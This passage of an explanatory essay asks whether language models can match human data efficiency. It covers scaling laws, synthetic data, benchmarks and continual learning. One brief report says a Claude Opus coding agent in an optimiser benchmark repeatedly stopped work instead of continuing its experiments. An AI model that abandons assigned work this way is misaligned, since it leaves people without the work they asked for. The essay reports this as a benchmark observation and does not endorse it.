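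The small models are better evidence. Frank says that a model trained on only as much data as a child gets talks nonsense. If breadth of knowledge fully explained why language models need more data than people, such a model would speak competently about a narrow range of topics, as a three-year-old does.

### The price of one more skill

Patel argues that a language model needs more training to learn a new skill than an educated adult does, even if we count pretraining as making up for everything that evolution, the senses and school do for a person. He says that a programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn a new language, but a pretrained AI model does.

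Patel suggests reading the job advertisements of Mercor and Surge, which supply AI laboratories with training data. The companies look for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draw up market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The model then practises on the resulting tasks. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model trained with GRPO attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

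Patel says that this industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, but he gives no source. Ho, who sells such data, is betting that $100 billion will flow into the industry. Whatever the exact amount, laboratories would hardly keep spending so much on expert examples if their models could learn the same skills from a short manual and a few corrections.

The usual explanations for the pretraining ratio don't work well here. Evolution can't explain why a model needs thousands of examples to learn to tidy up a Word file, since none of our ancestors ever did it. A person's years of seeing and touching things give her little advantage, because most of the work is text. The breadth of what models learn doesn't explain the gap either, because we are counting the data for one skill. The model even starts ahead, because it was trained on far more text about formatting,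 securities law and market research than the person who is about to learn them has read.

But not every task needs Patel's "hundreds of experts". In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) took a Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it further on each of 30 specialised tasks in areas such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples per task. On some tasks the model matched people after a few dozen examples, which a human trainee might need too. Other tasks took thousands, and performance usually levelled off before 5,000. The tasks mainly had short, exact answers, such as sorting customer inquiries into categories, and were much simpler than drafting a securities filing.

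Laboratories may also buy more data than a model needs. A trainee only has to format documents the way her own firm likes them, but a commercial model has to satisfy thousands of firms, including some with very odd templates. Because so many customers share the cost, the thousandth example may be worth buying even if the first fifty taught the model most of the skill. The variety of customers therefore partly explains why developers use so much data even for a single skill. A model can also read a manual during a session.

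The most dramatic comparison comes from driving, though self-driving cars are not language models. According to the Transformer article, its writer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads alone.

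A learner driver also brings 16 years of experience of how things move. Patel says that even counting those years, the learner needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla. That looks a little high for Waymo's real driving. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, while Waymo's 200 million real miles take about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, or about 70 times as long. Adding 2 billion simulated miles raises the ratio to nearly 800.

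Waymo's total also includes every trip its cars have made with paying passengers, so it doesn't measure how far they had to drive before they were good enough. The company needs its cars to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed her test, and learning about rare accidents takes many miles. Driving is therefore a looser comparison than the Word files, where the person's extra experience matters less and the standards are more similar.

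A fair test would give people and a pretrained model the same instructions for a task new to both, and count how many examples each needs to reach the same score. Je and Raffel provide only the model's side of this comparison. They had estimates of how well people do on their 30 tasks, but not of how many examples those people needed.

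## Whether computing power can replace data

The computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers could use the extra computing power in place of extra text, for example by building models so large that they learn far more from each page, premise 4 would be false for data.

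### What a larger model saves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the next-token loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training data. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, doubling the model's size removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the third.

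To see how much data size can replace, take a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its computing budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more weights has to manage with about 1% fewer tokens. That swap lowers the second term by α% and raises the third by β%. At the optimum, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

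The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it can reach the same loss with fewer tokens, D′, where

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, this is about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data.

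Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding β had distorted the published formula, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. With the refitted exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the saving is 7.1. Changing either exponent by its standard error of 0.02 gives a saving between 6.6 and 7.8.

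A more serious worry is that the formula itself may fail for models that are very large for their data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found errors of several percent in such cases. They corrected the formula by raising the sum of the last two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Two models still have equal loss exactly when the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the expression for the saving stays the same, but the fitted exponents change. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to two sets of training runs, one of their own and one, called Farseer, from another team.

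| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Farseer runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Farseer runs, corrected formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues' runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| The same runs, corrected formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

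Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the saving at a factor of about 10 and says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true for every set of constants in the table, but not for every possible set. If α and β were both 0.06, the saving would be a factor of about 100,000.

He was replying to the hope that models will learn as efficiently as people once they are as large as a brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, models would have to grow 20-fold to match the brain. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, a compute-optimal model that grew 20-fold could reach the same loss as before with about a quarter of the data.

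The saving in data is greater when a model is small relative to its training set. Many commercial models are, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention models with 2,000 training tokens per weight, a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, an infinitely large model could match such a model with one billion weights using about 1/160 of the text. Most of that saving, though, comes from undoing the developers' choice to train a small model on extra text. Even a 160-fold saving would leave a large gap between models and people, because the published training sets are at least 74,000 times larger than the number of words Patel thinks a person hears and reads by 18.

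So size alone can't close the gap, which supports premise 4. But the formula describes models trained on fresh text throughout, with roughly standard settings, so we can't use it to predict what a different way of training would achieve.

### How long the text will last

Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. If computing power grows fourfold in a year, it is therefore best used by doubling both. A developer that started with the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025 and doubled its data every year would need 288 trillion tokens after three years. The web would grow by about 9% in that time.

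*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (Fraij and Dauncey, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the stock of public human text may run out within this decade. Researchers still cite that estimate in 2026. At these growth rates, a stock ten times larger would last only about three and a half years longer, so the exact size of the stock does not change the date much. Developers also have other options, such as buying private text or using less text than the formula recommends.

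Developers can accept inefficient learning as long as text is plentiful. A shortage would not make models any less efficient, but once text runs out, developers will need another method to keep improving them.

### Getting more from the same text

One obvious remedy is to use the same text several times. In a 2023 study, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit quickly shrank after that (summarised in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026).

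Kim and colleagues studied how to train models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel estimates an 18-year-old has encountered, with no limit on computing power. With the usual settings, too many passes through the data made a model worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger also stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the training text that don't recur elsewhere. An infinitely large model would presumably not have achieved the saving in data that the Chinchilla law predicts here.

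The first change was to strengthen weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in the text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance again improved with model size, and the best model performed as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text.

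Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately, each with a different random starting point and text order, and averaged their predictions. This may help because each model learns different useful features of the text. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion weights, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The savings were similar when the researchers used up to 1.6 billion tokens, but a leading model's training set is thousands of times larger.

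Users could run one small model instead of the whole ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight small models to generate new text, then trained a single model of the same small size on this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best model trained alone.

The clearest case so far of computing power replacing data comes from a later benchmark, Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much computing power as they like, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold reduction in the data needed, achieved within a few weeks. An ensemble with 18 billion weights in total matched the loss that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. The ensemble had 180 weights for every token of text, whereas a compute-optimal model has about one weight for every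 20 tokens.

Another idea is to replace next-token prediction with diffusion, in which a model learns to fill in words that have been blanked out of a passage. Fraij and Dauncey compared the two methods on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The next-token model did better, with a loss of 6.58 bits per token against at most 7.08 for diffusion. But that is very little text, and Prabhudesai and colleagues had reported in 2025 that diffusion does better when data is scarce.

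### Text that models write

Developers can also have a model write more text. In a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, March 2026), the same Stanford group again started with 200 million tokens, in 164,000 web documents. An existing model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. A small new model trained on the originals and the rewrites performed as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much real text.

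Joining all the versions of a document into one long document, with the original last, raised the saving to 1.64. The best method, with a saving of 1.80, split each original into pieces and inserted explanations, written by Llama, of how each piece leads to the next. Its advantage over simple rewriting grew with the amount of text Llama wrote.

However, Llama had itself learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so its explanations may pass on knowledge that the small model could never have got from the 164,000 documents. Kim and colleagues reply that a new model five times larger gained more from Llama's text, whereas a model that was merely catching up with its teacher should gain less as it gets stronger. The argument is reasonable, but even the larger model was much weaker than Llama. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same Llama model improved at a factual task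 by training on its own rewrites. This is better evidence, though that model had already finished pretraining. Settling the matter would require training the model that writes the explanations on the same limited text, and Kim and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do this at a scale where that model would be any good.

Stern and colleagues tested whether artificial data that contains no human knowledge of the world could prepare models for language. They first trained models on patterns such as correctly nested brackets, or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. With the same total computing power, models trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens of real text always had a lower loss than models trained on the patterns first. Adding the patterns on top of the usual training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion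 tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on language.

The same study gives a reason to be cautious about claims of data efficiency. Stern and colleagues first reproduced an earlier result in which grid patterns had improved a model's predictions by 5.4%. They then gave both this model and the ordinary one better starting weights, and the difference vanished. The original comparison had favoured the grid patterns because the ordinary model was poorly set up.

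### What HRM-Text learned from

In May 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sapient Intelligence, made a much bigger claim in *HRM-Text*. They trained a model with a billion weights on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.7% on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects. Qwen3.5 2B, which is twice the size and was trained on 900 times as much text, scored 53.0% on GSM8K and 64.5% on MMLU.

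The network is unusual because it runs through the same layers several times before each prediction, with one part updating more often than the other. But its training text is unusual too. The model was trained only on questions and instructions paired with answers, not on raw web pages or books, and it had to predict only the answers.

Wang and colleagues drew the 40 billion tokens from a collection of 176.5 billion. Most of the collection consists of general instructions and answers, many of them adapted from existing datasets for language tasks. The rest includes rewritten Wikipedia material, mathematics problems, sudoku puzzles and textbook exercises. Wang and colleagues tagged many of the answers as synthetic. They removed long chains of reasoning that other models, trained with reinforcement learning, had written, but kept the final solutions.

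Other language models wrote part of the text. If documents within each set are of average length, the sampling limits leave about 12 billion tokens from sets with synthetic answers, or roughly 30% of the total. Wang and colleagues do not name the models, but any model that can write good solutions to hard mathematics problems has presumably been trained on far more than 40 billion tokens.

The paper's own comparisons suggest that the choice of text explains much of the result in mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with a billion weights on the same kind of text, questions and answers, with the ordinary objective of predicting every token. It scored 48.4% on GSM8K and 35.4% on MATH, a harder set of problems, which is close to Qwen3.5 2B's 53.0% and 34.2%. It was still far behind Qwen on MMLU, with 40.6% against 64.5%.

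The other changes also helped. When the ordinary network had to predict only the answers and could take in the whole question at once, its GSM8K score rose to 75.1%. Switching to the new network raised the score to 84.5%. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the training text contained questions from the tests, and found a possible effect on only one test. Their check looks for matching strings of words, so it would not detect training questions that are merely similar to test questions.

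HRM-Text is good evidence that a small model can learn school mathematics without itself training on trillions of tokens, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build such a model if no earlier model had trained on that many.

### How far these savings go

| Method | Real text available | Saving | Text from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million tokens | 2.09 times | None |
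| The same, with an ensemble of five | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | None |
| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 100 million tokens | 10 times | None |
| Long synthetic documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.80 times | Rewrites or explanations by Llama |
| HRM-Text (Wang and colleagues) | 40 billion tokens in all | 100 to 900 times, compared with other models | Roughly 30% |

We can't multiply these figures, because the methods overlap and start from different baselines. The largest saving without help from other models is tenfold. If that held for a training set like DeepSeek's, it would cut the data needed from 74,000 times a person's words to 7,400 times. Part of the remaining gap would exist because a model learns many more subjects than a person does. Further savings may be possible, since Q Labs reached its figure within weeks, on a problem that few researchers had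 worked on while text was plentiful.

It is hard to say whether such savings count against premise 4, which is about scaling with much the same method. Stronger weight decay changes one setting. An ensemble is several ordinary models, and training more of them uses more computing power. If a sceptic counts even these changes as new methods, premise 4 becomes almost trivially true, because developers adjust their settings all the time. If these changes count as scaling, scaling has already reduced the need for data somewhat, though nowhere near enough to remove it.

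### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposes a new method. According to Transformer, he said before leaving Meta that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He has since started a company, AMI Labs, to build on a design he calls the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

A language model predicts the exact next token, and a comparable video model would predict every pixel. A JEPA system compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts only the description of what comes next. Given a video of a cup falling off a table, for example, it should predict that the cup will end up on the floor, but not the shape of every reflection on the way down. It therefore uses less computation on details that nobody could predict.

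A computer can still calculate the objective for any recording without anyone labeling it. But the objective isn't a faithful measure of what people want, and it can go wrong in a way that next-token prediction can't. If the system gave every scene the same description, all its predictions would be correct and it would have learned nothing, so its designers have to prevent this.

JEPA also needs training data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language model, which supports using a richer source of data rather than less data. He may be right that video contains more useful information about the physical world than text does, and cameras can supply an almost unlimited amount of it. It's less clear how much video would help with subjects such as tax law.

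Transformer describes a robot, controlled by a version called V-JEPA 2, that moved unfamiliar objects on command. That is a good sign for learning from few examples, but so far planning with such systems works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun also wants a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, which will need some standard for which consequences are good.

### When a checker can stand in for data

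Reinforcement learning uses computing power to make data. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 1% of its attempts, using 2,000 tokens per attempt. 1,000 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions, which a checker can pick out. Developers then have 20,000 tokens of worked examples that no person wrote, after generating two million tokens. If the success rate is 0.01%, producing the same number of examples takes a hundred times as much computing power. If it is zero, no amount of computing power will produce any, so language models still need a great deal of human text first.

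Self-play avoids this difficulty in games such as Go. Two copies of a program play each other, and the rules determine the winner. Even if both copies start by making random moves, one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game. As it improves, so does its opponent, so each side keeps winning about half the time and the games stay suitably difficult. This allowed AlphaGo Zero to learn without human games, though it had to play millions of its own.

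Most tasks for language models have no opponent that improves as the model does. In mathematics, one copy of a model could set problems for another, and a proof checker could grade the answers. But the checker only tests whether a proof is correct, so it would accept endless trivial variations on the same theorem, and something else has to judge which problems are worth solving.

A clear objective can therefore make up for a shortage of examples if a model can attempt the task many times and sometimes succeeds. Data can also make up for the lack of a clear objective, as with the judge models that compare stories.

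| | Plenty of relevant data | Little relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear objective** | School mathematics: train on human solutions, then practise against a checker | Go without human games: generate data by self-play |
| **Unclear objective** | Writing a story: predict human text, then use a judge that has learned from it | Saving a particular restaurant: neither remedy is available |

Premise 2 is too strong if it means that every success in machine learning needed both a clear objective and data that people had collected. AlphaGo Zero had a clear objective but no collected data, while pretraining uses collected data without a clear objective. A more accurate premise is that developers have always had at least one of the two, which makes the sceptic's best cases those that lack both.

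Even there, the data is only partly missing. The restaurant owner has a few months of accounts, and a model's training data will include text about thousands of other restaurants. But the model lacks data about why customers stopped coming to this one. In an election the objective is clear, but computing power can't use it to generate examples, because nobody can replay the campaign.

### Searching for a better learner

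Language models might also overcome their need for data indirectly, if a model that learns inefficiently can discover how to build one that learns efficiently. This search has a clear objective. Researchers can fix a set of training text, as Slowrun does, and measure each new method by its loss on text held out of training. Models are best at tasks like this, where a computer can score every attempt and repeat the experiment as often as the budget allows.

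Some researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. The AI company Prime Intellect had coding agents compete in a benchmark that fixes the text, the architecture and the size of a small GPT model. Entrants can change only the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights) and related settings such as the learning rate. The aim is to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. If each step uses the same amount of fresh text, fewer steps also mean less data. Entries must also show that their results aren't due to random variation, so nobody can win by repeating a run until one happens to do well.

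The Claude Opus agent repeatedly stopped work instead of continuing to run experiments. The Codex agent never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

Stern and colleagues used a language model for a narrower job in their study of artificial data. Their program, LLMTuna, gives the model the settings and results of earlier training runs, and the model proposes settings for the next run. Each run is scored by its loss on held-out text. They found that LLMTuna needed fewer trials than Optuna, a standard statistical tool for the same purpose.

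Both projects tune a known method, and neither has produced a learner anywhere near as efficient as a person. The gains from tuning may also run out quickly. A learner thousands of times more efficient would probably need a new idea, perhaps one that performs worse than existing methods while it is still crude. An automated search that keeps only what lowers the loss would discard such an idea. But human researchers have the same difficulty, and models have recently found new ideas in mathematics when a checker could confirm their success.

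Loss on a fixed text also may not be the right target. These experiments have to be small to be affordable, and an improvement on 100 million tokens may vanish at a billion, as the advantage from artificial patterns did. Loss on a fixed text also doesn't measure whether a learner would do better by choosing what to look at or asking questions, as children do. A better target might be the number of examples a system needs to reach a given score on new tasks. This is harder to set up but just as easy to calculate, provided the developers keep writing new tasks so that the search can't adapt to the old ones.

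If such a search succeeded, premise 4 could still be true, because the new learner would not be a scaled-up version of today's language models. But language models would have helped build it, so anyone who had concluded from premise 4 that general intelligence was far off would have been wrong.

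## Learning during use

Even if training never becomes much more efficient, a trained model might still learn a new job quickly. Patel sets out this reply on behalf of the laboratories in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In steps, it runs:

- (a) Practice on millions of varied, checkable tasks gives a model a general skill at solving problems.
- (b) Developers share the cost of this training across all sessions, so its inefficiency hardly matters.
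- (c) What matters is how well the finished model learns within a session, and this improves with more reinforcement learning.
- (d) Sessions will become long enough to hold everything a new employee learns in her first six months, so the weights need not change after deployment.

Therefore language models can learn new jobs as they work, however much data their training used.

Patel accepts the point about cost. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before she can program competently. She would reach retirement age with most of her training still ahead of her, and even a trained person can work on only one project at a time. A model can read the code once and then work in any number of sessions. If training cost $1 billion and the model served 10 billion sessions, the training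 cost would be ten cents per session.

But cost-sharing works only for skills that many customers need. A restaurant might want a model to know which of its suppliers delivers late, and an office might want it to know who really approves budgets. Hardly anyone else would pay for the model to learn these things, so it has to learn them on the job.

### Three lines of an invented notation

Suppose a user pastes these lines into a session:

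mip 4 9 = 4 9 4 9

mip 7 = 7 7

lun 1 2 3 4 = 4 3 2 1

The user then asks the model to complete "mip lun 5 8 =". In the examples, "mip" repeats whatever follows it and "lun" reverses it. So "lun 5 8" gives 8 5, and repeating that gives 8 5 8 5. The model cannot copy the answer from the examples, because none of them combines the two words.

The model works this out without changing its weights. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from relevant earlier tokens. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a simple attention circuit, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. This copying is enough to continue a repeated name but not to combine "mip" and "lun", and researchers understand the circuits for combining them less well.

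Pretraining can produce the ability to learn during use, although nobody sets it as an objective. A physics paper defines its own symbols, and a novel introduces its own characters. These differ between documents, so a model cannot predict them all from memory, but it can learn them from the opening pages and use them to predict the rest. Better predictions lower the next-token loss, so training strengthens the ability to learn this way.

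Varied text matters because a model trained on only a few conventions could memorise them. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of numbers, each generated by a hidden formula. Transformers that had seen few formulas treated every new list as if one of those formulas had produced it, but those trained on enough different formulas could work out new ones. This supports the laboratories' hope that varied training produces a general ability to learn, though all the formulas were of the same simple kind.

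### Learning from a manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on much longer material. Experts wrote or adapted 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so memory was little help. With the documents, the models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

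In one task, the model works from a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants hazardous cargo delivered urgently and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function. But it left out the airspace request that the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

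This scoring is strict because a model has to meet every criterion to pass a task, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass a typical task about 25% of the time (0.92^16.6). Real mistakes are not independent, but a model that scores 23.7% may still have learned most of what it read. Whether that is good enough depends on what it missed. For example, a drone operator could not overlook the airspace request.

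The missing details were usually in the material provided. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the required items it examined to the task or its documents, which stated 71.6% of them explicitly. Yet twelve methods for helping models use the documents worked little better than showing a model all the material.

Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to discover a rule from experimental records or a simulation. The restaurant owner's problem is closer to this kind of task, because no manual explains why her customers left.

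It is hard to say how well people would do. Dou and colleagues set no human baseline, because the experts who wrote the documents already knew the answers and other people might lack the background. They suggest giving novices the documents and the same amount of time to study them. Many people would probably also miss at least one of 17 criteria.

Newer models are not always better at this. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than its predecessor, partly because it lost track of long chains of reasoning. All ten models are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that learning within a session has since improved greatly, at least when the model gets exact feedback.

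### Getting better with practice

A new employee should also need less help with her fortieth task than with her first. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, measures whether models improve in this way in six kinds of work. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose columns have cryptic names such as "vrf", which records whether a product review is verified. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through the questions, many of the names and formats change.

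The researchers compare each system with a version of itself that starts every question afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a model saves 20% of its queries when it starts afresh and 40% when it can use its experience, its gain is the extra 20 points divided by the 80 points it could still have saved, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history kept in the session, had the best average gain across the six kinds of work, at 25.4%. Even an ideal learner would fall short of 100%, because it would have to explore before it knew what the columns meant.

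Asawa and colleagues found that keeping a model's full history generally worked better than using special memory software, but the comparison depends on the model and the measure. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November 2026, GPT-5.4 had a higher gain with a memory system called Mem0 (22.4%) than with its full history (18.9%), but a lower overall score. The leaderboard had no results from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations, and Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for some tasks.

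Models often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, which is a more serious problem for the laboratories' reply. A model that wrongly concludes in its first week that rent is the restaurant's problem might misread months of evidence about the menu.

### What a session can hold

During a session, a model stores a record of every token in its KV cache. In Patel's example, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, the cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. At his rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 2 million words in six months of full-time work. If each word counts as one token, the cache would need about 670 gigabytes, almost five times as much as the model's weights.

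That would be expensive but possible. Video is much harder, because an hour takes up about a million tokens. A recording of the employee's screen over the same six months would need about 330,000 gigabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but they would have to store hundreds of times less to make this practical.

Llama 3's weights, by contrast, amount to only about 0.075 bits per training token, roughly a 35-millionth of what the cache stores per token. Patel thinks people learn a job more by compressing it into intuitions than by keeping a full record, and that this compression helps them generalise.

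Models also tend to do worse as the material gets longer. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20% from inputs of up to 15,000 tokens, the shortest group, to inputs of over 120,000. The longer inputs may have come with harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel that models can get worse when developers train them on short contexts and then offer long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't automatically prepare a model for long ones. If so, such practice seems even less likely to prepare a model to build a company, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

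A model loses what it learned during a session when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person cannot form new lasting memories. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests a workaround that combines long sessions with good summaries and detailed documentation, which the model can read in later sessions.

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines students who each try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to the next beginner. None of them would learn to play. Notes would work better for running a restaurant, because an owner can put much of what she knows into words. But in tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less when it kept notes (18.2%) than when it kept its full history (25.4%).

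### Why new learning damages old skills

In continual learning, a model's weights change after deployment, and the model should keep its earlier skills. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old skills when a network trains on something new.

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show why this happens:

output = a × first input + b × second input

Suppose a model multiplies its first input by a weight a and its second by a weight b, then adds the results. It has learned that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. Now it is trained on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is zero, changing b would make no difference, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 4 instead of 2. Training on the old and new examples together, which researchers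 call replay, would find weights of 3 and −1, which fit both. However, a developer who updates a language model can't easily replay an example of everything the model has learned.

The brain seems to avoid the problem by using two systems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually, more like an artificial network.

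Learning from only a few examples makes forgetting harder to avoid, because it may require a large change to the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting grows with the size of the change. It also reports that Qwen3 models taught twenty facts, one after another, were better at using a new fact to answer unseen questions if they had trained on varied examples of it instead of exact repetition. An ordinary session may mention a fact only once, so something has to generate the varied examples.

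*CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger language models forget more. If this also holds for the leading models, scaling them up would make it harder for them to learn during use.

### Recent methods

Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech developed Synapse, a method in which a second model turns new information into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers for training the first. They tested it on invented events from the 2030s, which no model could have known. Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly after training with Synapse, compared with 53.73% after a rival method. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

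*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studied how training on new text makes a model forget what it learned earlier. Training on Korean text makes each correct Korean token more likely and every other token slightly less likely, including English tokens that never appear in the new text. The paper found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights that score these rarely seen tokens. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. But the models were trained on large bodies of new text rather than on a few experiences at work.

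In October 2026, Google Research published a method in which a model alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During sleep it moves that information into unused parts of the network, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones, and then practises on examples it generates itself. Google reports that a model taught to translate one new language after another hardly got worse at the earlier ones, whereas with standard fine-tuning it forgot them.

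Patel is most hopeful about on-policy self-distillation, which trains one copy of a model, the student, to match another copy, the teacher. In the invented notation example, only the teacher has the three lines in its context. The student completes "mip lun 5 8 =", and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives the first 8 in the answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, training raises the student's probability. With enough practice, the student can use the notation without the lines.

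This method needs no checker, and it gives the student feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. It also trains the student to do the work rather than recite a transcript of the session. But the student will also copy the teacher's mistakes, and models often repeat their early mistakes. Patel imagines a user giving a thumbs up or down after a week's work to decide whether the student should learn from it. That would filter out a disastrous week, but probably not one wrong belief in an otherwise good week.

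*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several of these approaches. Different kinds of change needed different methods. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

Continual learning also requires improvements to build on each other. In a November 2026 preprint, a model with 27 billion weights directly edited some of them after examining its answers to math practice problems. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started from the original weights, so the study didn't test whether the gains would accumulate.

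Products already learn from use in simple cases. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates its model from over 400 million requests a day. The objective is always to predict which edits programmers accept. Patel says no one has yet shipped a model that learns different things for different users, because one user's sessions don't supply enough data to train it.

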